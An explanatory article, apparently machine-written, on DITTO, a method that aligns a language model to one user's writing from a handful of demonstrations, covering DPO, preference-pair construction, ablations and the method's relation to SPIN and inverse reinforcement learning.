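# Aligning a language model to one user from a handful of demonstrations

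## What it means to align a language model to one user

Aligning a language model to one user means adjusting it so that its answers suit that person rather than people in general. The adjustment can be extra text in the prompt or a change to the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Since about 2024, researchers have tried to do this with very few demonstrations, often fewer than ten. A demonstration is a prompt paired with a response that the user wrote or edited until satisfied.

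Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) asked a participant to write an email to a friend about a recent film or television programme, and supplied a draft by OpenAI's GPT-4 to edit or ignore (*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, appendix). The draft recommends *Inception*. It praises the visuals and Leonardo DiCaprio, avoids spoilers, and includes a line about catching up soon. The participant kept almost none of it. The new subject line is "WTF even happens in Tenet?", and most of the email is a failed attempt to explain how people in that film move backwards through time. The writer has seen it three times and still cannot follow it, but recommends it for the effects.

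The draft's English is fine, and a stranger grading the two emails might well prefer it. The annotators whose judgements shape a commercial model are in the same position as that stranger. Gröner and Chiou (2026) point out in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* that the user then has to spend time editing to fix the mismatch. In the study by Shaikh and colleagues, participants often changed nearly half of GPT-4's text before they were satisfied.

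### Why pooled feedback produces a generic voice

To turn a raw language model into an assistant, developers usually fine-tune it on example answers and then collect comparisons. An annotator reads two answers to one prompt and picks the better, which yields a preference pair: one answer labelled chosen, the other rejected. Behind the choice developers posit a reward $r(x,y)$, a number standing for how much the judge values answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Nobody observes the reward directly. Developers infer it from the choices, commonly with the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

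$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give even odds. A gap of 0.405 gives a 60 per cent chance that the judge picks the better answer.

Training then changes the policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The aim is to maximise

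$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model rated improbable. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of departing from the reference. Without the penalty, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, the policy could wander off to texts on which the estimated reward is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The policy that solves the problem exactly is

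$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

Much of the generic voice follows from this formula. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives an example in which 60 per cent of annotators prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer answers with caveats. Suppose one reward function fits all their votes, and the reference model writes both kinds equally often. The odds of a direct answer under the best policy are then $1.5^{1/\beta}$ to one. At $\beta = 1$ the model reproduces the 60/40 split. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are 58 to one, and at $\beta = 0.05$ they are above 3,300 to one. At these lower values, the model rarely writes the answers with caveats that 40 per cent of annotators preferred, although no annotator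 called those answers bad.

Real training may not reach this optimum, but experiments show a drift towards it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned three models towards one side of cultural-value disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon took the trained side in most of their ordinary answers. With further training, they also became worse at taking the other side when a prompt explicitly told them to. The training signal was deliberately one-sided and consisted of multiple-choice questions about values, so the result applies to prose style only by analogy. If it does carry over, a model trained on one voice will be worse at writing in a different one when the user asks for it in the prompt.

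Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that another cause is annotators' systematic preference for familiar text, and they report finding this bias in preference datasets. If so, annotators would favour stock phrases even if they all had the same tastes. This bias may also be a reason to learn from what a person writes rather than from which answers that person picks.

Researchers disagree about how uniform these models' output is. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares news prose by people and by two generations of models, and finds that the 2025 models vary less in vocabulary and grammar than either the older models or the human writers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a prominent claim that models converge on the same answers. They attribute much of the measured sameness to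 the answers responding to the same prompt, though some remained after they allowed for this. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some combinations of model and data produce too much variety. The individual user's complaint would remain even if the output were varied, since a model could write a hundred quite different emails about a film without producing one that this participant would send.

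### The shortage of examples

The usual remedy would be more training data of the right kind, but the amount needed is an obstacle. *LIMA* (2023) became known for using only 1,000 carefully curated examples, and even those took considerable mental effort to write. Shaikh and colleagues estimate that learning from comparisons takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of pairs. Makers of general assistants use far more data. Meta tuned Llama 3.3 70B on more than 10 million samples, a figure quoted in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026).

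*LIMA* used 1,000 examples to teach a base model to answer prompts of every sort, which is a wider task than learning how one person writes emails. Fine-tuning was known to work at that scale, but nobody established 1,000 as the minimum for a personal style. Even a tenth as many would mean editing a hundred texts until each was satisfactory, and few people would do that to get help with their correspondence. Many people have archives of sent mail, but those messages rarely come with prompts, and there is no archive for a new kind of task.

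### Three routes from the same few texts

Few-shot prompting places the user's examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Shaikh and colleagues introduced a few writing samples, listed each earlier prompt with the user's text, and asked the model to answer the new prompt in the same manner. The model then samples from $\pi(y \mid \text{examples}, x)$ instead of $\pi(y \mid x)$, and the effect disappears if the user deletes the examples. The method needs no training and works on models whose weights the user cannot change, but it can only use abilities the model still has.

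Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the weights to make the example texts more probable. It minimises the average of $-\log \pi(y^E \mid x)$, where $y^E$ is the user's text. Dierking and colleagues note that, when nothing limits the policy, the optimal solution gives the target text probability one. With seven demonstrations, a large model can come close to reciting them, so whoever trains it has to stop early. SFT also doesn't specifically penalise what the user dislikes, such as the wish to catch up soon. Other texts lose probability only because the total must stay at one.

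Changing every weight of a large model for each user would be expensive, so most work on personal models instead trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be switched on for one user. The common kind is low-rank adaptation, from *LoRA* (2021). It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a correction $\Delta W = BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a correction of rank $k$ to a matrix with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs, the adapter has $k(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$ trainable numbers, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains. At rank 16, which Shaikh and colleagues chose, the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 trainable numbers, less than one per cent of the matrix's roughly 16.8 million entries. Both SFT and preference training can use such an adapter, and removing it restores the original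 model.

Preference training changes the weights so that chosen answers gain probability relative to rejected ones. The older way of doing this fits a reward model first and then runs reinforcement learning against it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs no separate reward model. They solve the formula for the best policy for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

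Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer. But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. The probability of each observed choice then depends on nothing except the policy and the reference model, and training can make those choices more probable directly. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ the loss is

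$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right),$$

averaged over all pairs.

Shaikh and colleagues set $\beta = 0.05$ in their experiments. Before any training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$. If, after some training, the chosen text's log-ratio is $+10$ and the rejected text's is $-10$, the margin inside the brackets is $0.05 \times 20 = 1$ and the loss is about 0.313. A log-ratio of $+10$ makes the text about 22,000 times as probable as before. In an email of 200 tokens (the word pieces a model writes in), this means each token becomes about 5 per cent more probable on average.

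The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Values of $-10$ and $-30$ also give 0.313, but the user's text is then less probable than it was under the reference model. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has moved towards the user, because the model may only have moved further from the rejected texts.

When a model is aligned to one user, the reward in these formulas stands for how much that user would value an answer. The film emails already form one preference pair, with the *Tenet* email as chosen and GPT-4's draft as rejected. DITTO, the method of Shaikh and colleagues, makes many more pairs by ranking the user's texts above the model's own output.

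### Style, content and values

The *Tenet* email differs from the draft in several ways, and a user might want a model to copy only some of them. The differences in style are easy to see: the email uses capitals, slang and run-on sentences. The participant also changed the content by picking another film, describing the plot, which the draft avoided revealing, and mentioning that the friend likes *Inception*. No model could have gotten that last detail from the prompt, though the draft may have suggested it to the participant. The email also expresses an opinion, that good effects make up for an incomprehensible story. The participant's opinions depend on their values, such as what they care about in films or in friends, but we can mostly only guess at those from one email.

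A second participant in the same study mainly corrected the content of GPT-4's email, so a model that copied only the style of the corrected version would have missed most of the change. The task was to ask a faculty member for guidance on a mentorship application, and GPT-4 wrote several polite paragraphs asking for all kinds of advice. The participant kept the subject line and the formal tone but asked only which of a few named faculty members were taking students that summer.

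When a language model rewrites text, it tends to change the content along with the style. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), models revised student essays on self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". A Claude Haiku model, told to edit only the grammar, removed the "perhaps" and reversed the reason, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The paper also reports a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Essays that took neither side were nearly 70 per cent more common among those who relied heavily on a model. The trial assigned access to the model at random, but participants decided how much to use it, so some of that difference may come from the kind of people who chose to use it heavily.

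Inferring a user's values from text is harder still. Gârbacea suggests that a preference for answers that admit uncertainty may mean the user values epistemic humility. It may equally reflect a habit of phrasing picked up at work, and the two look alike in a handful of emails.

The DPO loss treats the labels on its pairs as correct, but a hurried email by the user is not obviously better than a careful draft by the model. It is also unclear in advance which of the three routes makes the best use of the same few texts, or how to tell. A text can have a good style match, meaning it reads as if the user had written it, but a poor wish match, meaning it is not what the user wanted for the task. An email in the participant's exact voice about the wrong film would be an example. Perhaps a model could do better with a preference profile, a plain-language description of what the user prefers, than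 with the raw examples. That would depend on whether people's writing reveals what they want and value, or only their style.

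## How DITTO turns a few examples into preference pairs

DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization) assumes that a text the user wrote is better than whatever the model writes for the same prompt. Each sample from the model therefore gives a preference pair, with the user's text as chosen and the sample as rejected. Generating samples takes only computing time, so seven demonstrations can give hundreds of pairs without the user labelling any. Shaikh and colleagues presented the method at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference.

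Most methods that train a model on its own samples need a way to grade them. In iterative DPO, as *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes it, developers first train a preference model on existing comparisons. The policy then generates several answers to each prompt, the preference model selects the best and the worst, and DPO trains on that pair. This consistently beats DPO on a fixed set of pairs, but the repeated sampling and grading take a lot of resources. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) raises the same problem for methods that consult a human annotator or a reward model during training. One user's seven texts would hardly be enough to train such a preference model. DITTO doesn't need one because the assumed ranking supplies every label.

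### From demonstrations to samples

Training starts with brief SFT on the demonstrations. Shaikh and colleagues stop it once the loss on a batch approaches 1.00, to avoid overfitting before preference training begins. If this loss is the usual average of $-\log$ probability per token, a value of 1.00 means that the model gives the tokens of the user's text a geometric mean probability of about 37 per cent ($e^{-1}$). A model that had memorised the emails would have a loss near zero, so at this point the model has picked up some of the user's style but is still some way from memorising the text.

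A frozen copy of this model, $\pi_0$, serves as the reference model for the rest of training. The paper's pseudocode is confusing because it uses $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model before SFT, while the text keeps the reference at the SFT policy. With $\pi_0$ as the reference, every text starts with a log-ratio of zero. If the reference were the original model, the demonstrations would start with a large positive log-ratio, because SFT has just made them more probable, and part of the margin that DPO trains for would already be there.

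Next, the model writes several answers to the prompt of each demonstration. The sampling temperature is 1.0, so the answers follow the model's own probabilities, with no extra weight on the likeliest words. Call this set of samples $\mathcal{D}_0$. A few DPO updates on pairs built from $\mathcal{D}_0$ turn $\pi_0$ into $\pi_1$. The new policy answers the same prompts again, which gives $\mathcal{D}_1$, and the cycle repeats. By the time the policy is $\pi_t$, the method has the ranking

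$$\mathcal{D}_0 \preceq \mathcal{D}_1 \preceq \dots \preceq \mathcal{D}_t \preceq \mathcal{D}_E,$$

where $\mathcal{D}_E$ is the set of demonstrations and $\preceq$ means that DITTO counts the texts on the right as at least as good as those on the left. Any two texts that answer the same prompt and stand at different places in the ranking can form a preference pair.

### Online, replay and intermodel pairs

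Online pairs make up 70% of each batch. They rank a demonstration above a sample from the current round, so they are the pairs that train against the model's current habits. For example, if the prompt is the one about a recent film, the model may now write casually but still close with a wish to catch up soon. The online pair then has the *Tenet* email as chosen and this sample as rejected. DPO can use the pair to directly lower the probability of that sample, which SFT cannot do.

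The label applies to the whole text, however, and the loss doesn't identify which words made the sample worse. Shaikh and colleagues print an email that a DITTO model wrote for the same participant, about a recipe for lentil bolognese. It is chatty and its sentences run on, much like the participant's, but it opens with a hope that the friend is doing well. That greeting appeared in GPT-4's draft about *Inception* but not in the participant's *Tenet* email. The participant's other demonstrations may have contained something similar, but the example shows how a stock phrase can survive training even when the texts containing it are rejected.

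Replay pairs, which make up 20 per cent of a batch, rank a demonstration above a sample from an earlier checkpoint. Online pairs lower the probability only of texts similar to those the current policy tends to write. Once the model stops closing with a wish to catch up, that line disappears from the fresh samples, so the online pairs no longer lower its probability and it could return a few updates later. Replay pairs keep the old samples in training as rejected texts. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent often trains on stored experience alongside new experience. Shaikh and colleagues expect that comparing demonstrations with samples from only one policy would lead to overfitting, as SFT does when data are scarce.

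The remaining 10 per cent are intermodel pairs, which contain no text by the user. The chosen text is a sample from a later checkpoint and the rejected text is a sample from an earlier one. In the other 90 per cent, the chosen text is always one of the same few demonstrations, and with only seven of them, a model trained on those pairs alone could achieve a low loss by memorising them. Intermodel pairs address this by rewarding text that the model composed itself. They also push the oldest samples down further than recent ones, so the reward implied by training declines in steps from the demonstrations to the earliest samples.

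This requires the further assumption that the model improves from round to round. Shaikh and colleagues do not claim to guarantee this, but they report that their models tended to improve in practice.

### The count with the published settings

With seven demonstrations and ten samples for each, a round produces 70 samples. Training runs for 40 gradient steps and the model resamples every 10 steps, so four rounds produce a total of 280 samples. A batch holds about 24 pairs, which at the stated shares is roughly 17 online, 5 replay and 2 intermodel pairs.

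The first round can use only online pairs because no earlier checkpoint exists yet. Its ten batches of 24 draw 240 pairs from just 70 possible ones, so each pair appears about 3.4 times on average. In each later round, about 168 of the 240 are online pairs, 48 are replay pairs and 24 are intermodel pairs.

Training uses a small fraction of the possible intermodel pairs. Two checkpoints with ten samples each give 100 pairs per prompt, or 700 over seven prompts. Four checkpoints can be paired in six ways, so 4,200 intermodel pairs are possible by the last round, and training uses at most 72 of them.

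The full run trains on about 960 preference pairs, and a demonstration is the chosen text in about 890 of them. Each of the seven demonstrations is therefore chosen about 127 times. DITTO generates many rejected texts but adds no new demonstrations, so the risk of memorising them remains throughout the run.

Shaikh and colleagues chose these settings by random search on one randomly selected author from each of their two benchmark collections, then used them for everyone else. They considered only two alternatives to the 70/20/10 mix of pairs: 50 per cent online with 25 per cent of each other kind, and 70 per cent online with 10 per cent replay and 20 per cent intermodel. Since the published mix was the best of only three tried on two authors, another user might do better with a different one. The learning rate for DPO is one in a million, a thirtieth of the rate for SFT, so each preference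 update is comparatively small.

### What happens when parts are missing

Shaikh and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones matter. They used emails and blog posts by ten authors from CMCC, a corpus of student writing. As the judge, GPT-4 compared two outputs with a held-out text by the author and chose the output more like that text.

| Version of DITTO | Win rate | Change in points |
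|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.1% | |
| Without intermodel pairs | 68.1% | −2.0 |
| Without replay pairs | 63.6% | −6.5 |
| All samples drawn at the start | 57.3% | −12.8 |
| Reference model updated each round | 45.8% | −24.3 |

The five versions' win rates average 61 per cent, but they would average 50 if the versions had been compared only with each other. The opponents must therefore have included weaker methods, presumably the prompting and fine-tuning baselines from the main benchmark. The percentages are most useful for ranking the five versions relative to each other.

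Fresh sampling and the frozen reference matter much more than intermodel pairs, which rank checkpoints against each other. Removing intermodel pairs lowers the win rate by two points, which could be chance, since DITTO's average win rate on the paper's other corpus had a standard error of 1.9 points across authors. Anyone who wants a simpler version of DITTO could leave these pairs out first. Replay pairs seem worth keeping, and they need no extra samples.

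Besides lacking fresh samples, the version that draws all its samples at the start loses the intermodel pairs, because every sample comes from $\pi_0$ and there are no later checkpoints to rank. Removing those pairs alone lowered performance by only two points, so most of the 12.8-point drop must have another cause.

### Why fresh samples are worth the trouble

The slope of the DPO loss partly explains this. At a margin of $m$ the slope is $-\sigma(-m)$, so a pair's effect on the weights is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.27 at a margin of 1 and about 0.05 at a margin of 3, so pairs that the model already separates well hardly change the weights.

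Samples from $\pi_0$ tend to become pairs of that sort. Since $\pi_0$ is also the reference model, the average log-ratio over the texts that $\pi_0$ writes is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\log \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_t\big) \le 0.$$

The average log-ratio over texts that the current policy writes is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_0)$, which is never negative. As training moves the policy away from its starting point, the log-ratios of old samples fall on average, and those of fresh samples average above zero.

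Suppose a demonstration has a log-ratio of $+20$, an old sample has $-40$ and a fresh one has $+10$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the old sample gives a margin of 3 and a push of 0.047, while the fresh sample gives a margin of 0.5 and a push of 0.38, which is eight times as strong. The fresh sample is also more useful to push against because it contains the model's current mistakes. After thirty updates, these might be an overdone imitation of the user's slang, which no sample from the start would have contained.

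The same arithmetic helps replay pairs prevent old habits from returning. While the model avoids an old habit, the pair's margin is wide and the pair has little effect on training. If the habit starts to return, the old sample becomes more probable, which narrows the margin and strengthens the pair's effect.

Work on larger datasets also favours training on a model's own output. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B by DPO on samples from a different model, aya-3B. The gains over the untrained baseline were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative. When trained on its own samples, EuroLLM-9B had won in 10 of 14 settings. *CroCo* studied cross-lingual training rather than personal style, but the comparison changed only the source of the samples.

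However, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites earlier findings that relying too heavily on a model's own current samples can make training unstable and sharply lower performance. DITTO's settings are weak evidence of a similar limit. Its search allowed resampling every 1, 5 or 10 steps and selected 10, the least frequent option, but the search was random and covered only one author per corpus.

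Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that DPO often moves a model away from rejected texts rather than towards chosen ones, because rejected texts dominate the loss. DITTO seems exposed to this problem, as its rejected texts are numerous and keep changing. The brief SFT at the start offers some protection because it directly raises the probability of the demonstrations. Cho and colleagues propose a version of DPO that bounds the influence of rejected texts, and DITTO could use it because its ranking works with any preference-training loss.

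### Why the reference model stays frozen

Updating the reference model each round hurt performance more than any other change, and the resulting model lost more comparisons than it won. This variant follows SPIN, an earlier method that also trains a model to prefer human texts to its own but was designed for thousands of demonstrations. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that the variant overfits.

A moving reference weakens the penalty for straying. When the current policy becomes the new reference, every margin returns to zero and each pair pushes at full strength again, including pairs that the model had already learned. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) gives the result for $N$ rounds that each reach their optimum:

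$$\pi_N \propto \pi_0 \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t\right).$$

If the reward is the same in every round, four rounds effectively divide $\beta$ by four, from 0.05 to 0.0125. In the earlier example of annotators split 60 to 40, a $\beta$ of 0.05 gave odds of about 3,300 to one for the majority's answer. At 0.0125 the odds are above 100 trillion to one. Forty small gradient steps move the model towards this optimum but leave it far short. With a moving reference, nothing pulls the model back to where it started.

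Errors also accumulate. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that if noisy preferences distort the policy in one round, the distorted policy becomes the standard for the next, and the bias can grow. DITTO's preferences are noisy whenever the model writes an email that the user would have liked better than the demonstration. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how this process ends in image generators. Once the moving reference starts to lose its ability to generate, it no longer restrains training, and the model degenerates.

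Other researchers have had good results with a moving reference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) mentions a method, M-DPO, that did better with a moving reference than with a fixed one. The paper on visual hallucinations presents the reset as an advantage, because a distant reference can hold the model back when later training examples are harder. The results most likely disagree because of the amount of data. A model trained on thousands of varied examples can learn a lot by moving further, but one trained on seven texts that each win 127 times will probably memorise them if it can move freely.

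The harm in the ablation may also have come from repeatedly resetting the reference model, rather than from lacking a fixed one. Shaikh and colleagues say that the choice of preference-training loss made little difference in practice, and they name SimPO, which has no reference model, as one that DITTO can use. If they did test SimPO and it worked about as well, a model can do without a fixed reference.

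### More samples and more rounds

Drawing more samples per demonstration steadily improves results. Shaikh and colleagues varied the number from two to ten, and the win rate at ten was 21 per cent higher, in relative terms, than at two. Results also varied less from author to author. With two samples each, seven demonstrations give only 14 online pairs a round, and in the first round every pair would have to come up about 17 times, compared with 3.4 times with ten samples. Ten was the largest number they tried, so the best value could be higher. Drawing more samples also makes training slower, since sampling is the slowest part of the method.

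The number of rounds has a less regular effect. The win rate after four rounds was 31.5 per cent higher than after one, in relative terms. Extra rounds add gradient steps as well as new samples, so the gain could come from either or both. But results were poor when all samples were drawn at the start, which suggests that the new samples account for a good part of it. The researchers tried at most four rounds and expect diminishing returns from more. Longer training also risks overfitting, because it reuses the same seven demonstrations.

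There is also a dip of 3.4 per cent at the second round, which Shaikh and colleagues attribute to noisier samples early in training. The dip is small but awkward for the intermodel pairs, which depend on each checkpoint being better than the one before. If the second round did make the model slightly worse, some pairs in later rounds ranked the worse set of samples above the better one.

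## The assumption that the user's text is better than the model's

No user checks the labels on DITTO's preference pairs. Shaikh and colleagues justify the labels by deriving the method from online imitation learning, in which a learner infers a reward and a policy together from an expert's behaviour and its own new attempts at the same task. The derivation assumes that the user's texts are the ones the user values most. It also uses a ranking of policies, which holds only on average, to label individual pairs of texts. Both steps can fail, for instance when the user wrote an email in a hurry or the model happens to write a good one.

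### Learning a reward and a policy together

The simplest kind of imitation learning copies what the expert does, which for a language model means SFT. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, then trains a policy to earn that reward. Demonstrations alone don't determine the reward, since even one that gave every text the same score would make the expert's texts optimal. An online method narrows the possible rewards by having the learner attempt the task. It finds a reward that scores the expert's behaviour above those attempts, trains the policy on it, and uses the policy's next attempts to test the reward again.

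Shaikh and colleagues write this as a problem with two players:

$$\min_r \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}^{\pi}, r), \qquad \max_\pi \mathcal{J}(\pi, r).$$

The reward player fits $r$ to $\mathcal{D}^{\pi}$, a set of preference pairs that includes samples from the current policy. Its loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model. The policy player maximises the expected reward, less the usual KL penalty. Each player's best move depends on the other's, so the researchers fix an order. For any reward, the policy player responds with the best possible policy:

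$$\min_r \; -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^{\pi}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi = \arg\max_{\pi'} \mathcal{J}(\pi', r).$$

DPO solves the inner problem exactly, so its substitution works here too, and the reward equals $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. Two rewards lead to the same policy only if they differ by such a constant, which doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt. A search over policies can therefore replace the search over rewards.

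The result is the DPO loss, except that the set of training pairs depends on the policy, whereas in ordinary DPO it is fixed. DITTO only approximates this objective, because it takes ten gradient steps on each set of samples before drawing new ones. The derivation does not require DPO. Shaikh and colleagues note that a few steps of a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm could update the policy instead.

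The set $\mathcal{D}^{\pi}$ may contain any comparisons that agree with the user's true reward. If it contains only comparisons between the expert and the current policy, and the objective includes a suitable regulariser, the problem becomes maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. That older method favours policies that are as random as possible while earning a high reward, so the policy stays random where the demonstrations give no guidance. The KL penalty generalises this idea, because staying close to a reference model that gave every text the same probability would mean being as random as possible. DITTO's reference is a fine-tuned language model, so where the demonstrations give no guidance, the policy stays close to that model's behaviour.

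### Rankings without a human judge

The idea of ranking a learner's own attempts automatically comes from work on simulated robots and Atari games. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) presents D-REX, a method for training a policy to outperform its demonstrator without asking anyone to rank demonstrations. D-REX first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator. It then adds increasing amounts of random noise to the copy's actions and ranks the results by noise level, assuming that more noise makes the performance worse. A neural network learns a reward that agrees with this ranking, and reinforcement learning trains a new policy on that reward. The learned reward will probably penalize features of the behaviour that become more common as the noise increases, and features that are equally common at every noise level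 will have little influence on it.

Brown and colleagues also prove that a ranking can help. In some tasks, a learned reward can correctly rate the expert's policy best but give the same score to a poor policy and a far worse one. Ranking those two policies rules that reward out. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each correct comparison eliminates the weights on one side of a plane. Under their bound, four random comparisons would remove 90 per cent of the ambiguity, and seven would remove 99 per cent. They add that nobody can draw such comparisons from the true reward in practice, so they use noise as a substitute.

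DITTO's intermodel pairs serve a similar purpose, because they force the implied reward to distinguish bad samples from slightly better ones. But the evidence for the ranking is weaker. Adding noise to a competent robot's actions nearly always makes it perform worse. DITTO ranks a checkpoint above its predecessor only because training should have improved it, and then uses that ranking in the same training.

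### Telling the user's texts apart from the model's

DITTO's closest relative among methods for language models is SPIN, which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, describe as a game between two versions of one model. The old version answers the prompts in a fine-tuning dataset. The new version learns to tell those answers from the dataset's own. With $y$ from the dataset and $y'$ from the old version $\pi_t$, the loss is

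$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

SPIN's loss has the same form as DITTO's, except that $\pi_t$ replaces the frozen reference. After each round, the new model becomes both the opponent and the reference. SPIN also never ranks two of the model's own answers against each other. It does have something like replay, because Chen and colleagues kept the previous round's samples in the training set in their experiments.

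Training with SPIN on 50,000 prompts raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, while further SFT on the same dataset improved it by no more than 1 per cent. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, and later gains shrank towards zero. The dataset, UltraChat, consists of dialogues that OpenAI's Turbo models produced, although the paper describes SPIN as learning from human-annotated data. SPIN therefore ranked a stronger model's answers above a weaker one's. That ranking was probably right for most prompts, but one person's emails have no such general advantage over a language model's.

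SPIN's loss does not actually require the dataset's answers to be better. Chen and colleagues interpret the function it learns as a degree of belief that an answer came from the dataset and not from the model. DITTO's online pairs allow the same interpretation. Take two texts $a$ and $b$, one by the user and one by the model, without knowing which is which. If $\pi_E$ is the distribution of the user's texts, the probability that the user wrote $a$ is

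$$\frac{\pi_E(a)\,\pi(b)}{\pi_E(a)\,\pi(b) + \pi_E(b)\,\pi(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_E(a)}{\pi(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_E(b)}{\pi(b)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $\log (\pi_E/\pi)$ as the reward. Given unlimited data, the reward that best fits the online pairs is therefore high for texts that the user is more likely to write than the model is, whether or not the user likes them. It measures authorship, so it is closer to style match than to wish match, though the two agree to the extent that people write what they want.

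Once the policy writes exactly like the user, this reward is the same for every text and there is nothing more to learn. Chen and colleagues prove, under certain conditions, that SPIN settles only at this point, and they acknowledge that it puts a ceiling on the model's performance. DITTO's frozen reference moves the resting point slightly. With online pairs alone, setting the best-fitting reward equal to $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ gives

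$$\pi \propto \pi_E^{\,1/(1+\beta)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/(1+\beta)}.$$

At $\beta = 0.05$, this blend gives about 95 per cent of the weight to the user and 5 per cent to the reference model. Both results assume plenty of texts for each prompt. DITTO usually has only one (two in the user study), and a policy that matched a single text exactly would recite it. DITTO therefore has to stop training well before it reaches the optimum of its objective.

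### Whether people write what they value most

In DITTO's formal argument, the expert policy is by definition the one that maximises the user's expected reward, and the demonstrations are samples from it. Brown and colleagues assume only that the demonstrator tries to do well, not that they succeed. They point out that some people can do a task but struggle to demonstrate it to a robot, while others cannot do it well at all. They add that a reward fitted to such behaviour may overfit to its flaws. Writing seems similar, since many people can recognise when an email is better than the one they would have written.

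Suppose a user replies on a phone to a message that contains two questions, forgets to answer one, and later supplies the reply as a demonstration. The model's sample answers both. DITTO labels the user's reply as chosen and trains against the model's complete one. The model may learn to be brief, which the user probably wants, but it may also learn to leave questions unanswered. With seven demonstrations, this reply would be the chosen text in about a seventh of the pairs that contain a demonstration.

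DITTO is also meant for users who put in little effort. In their user study, Shaikh and colleagues asked for two demonstrations for each of two prompts, to imitate a user who will do only the minimum. They also print several emails that one author wrote to invite lab mates out for ice cream. One begins with a pun on "EYE SCREAM" and complains about the heat, and another opens with "ATTENTION!!! VERY URGENT!!" If both emails earn the maximum reward, the author must value them equally, and no other email could be better. More likely, the author would have been happy with many different emails and wrote the ones that came to mind.

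Shaikh and colleagues also adapt a lemma from Brown and colleagues. It gives a condition under which the trained model earns more reward than the demonstrations, but no model can meet that condition if the demonstrations already earn the maximum reward.

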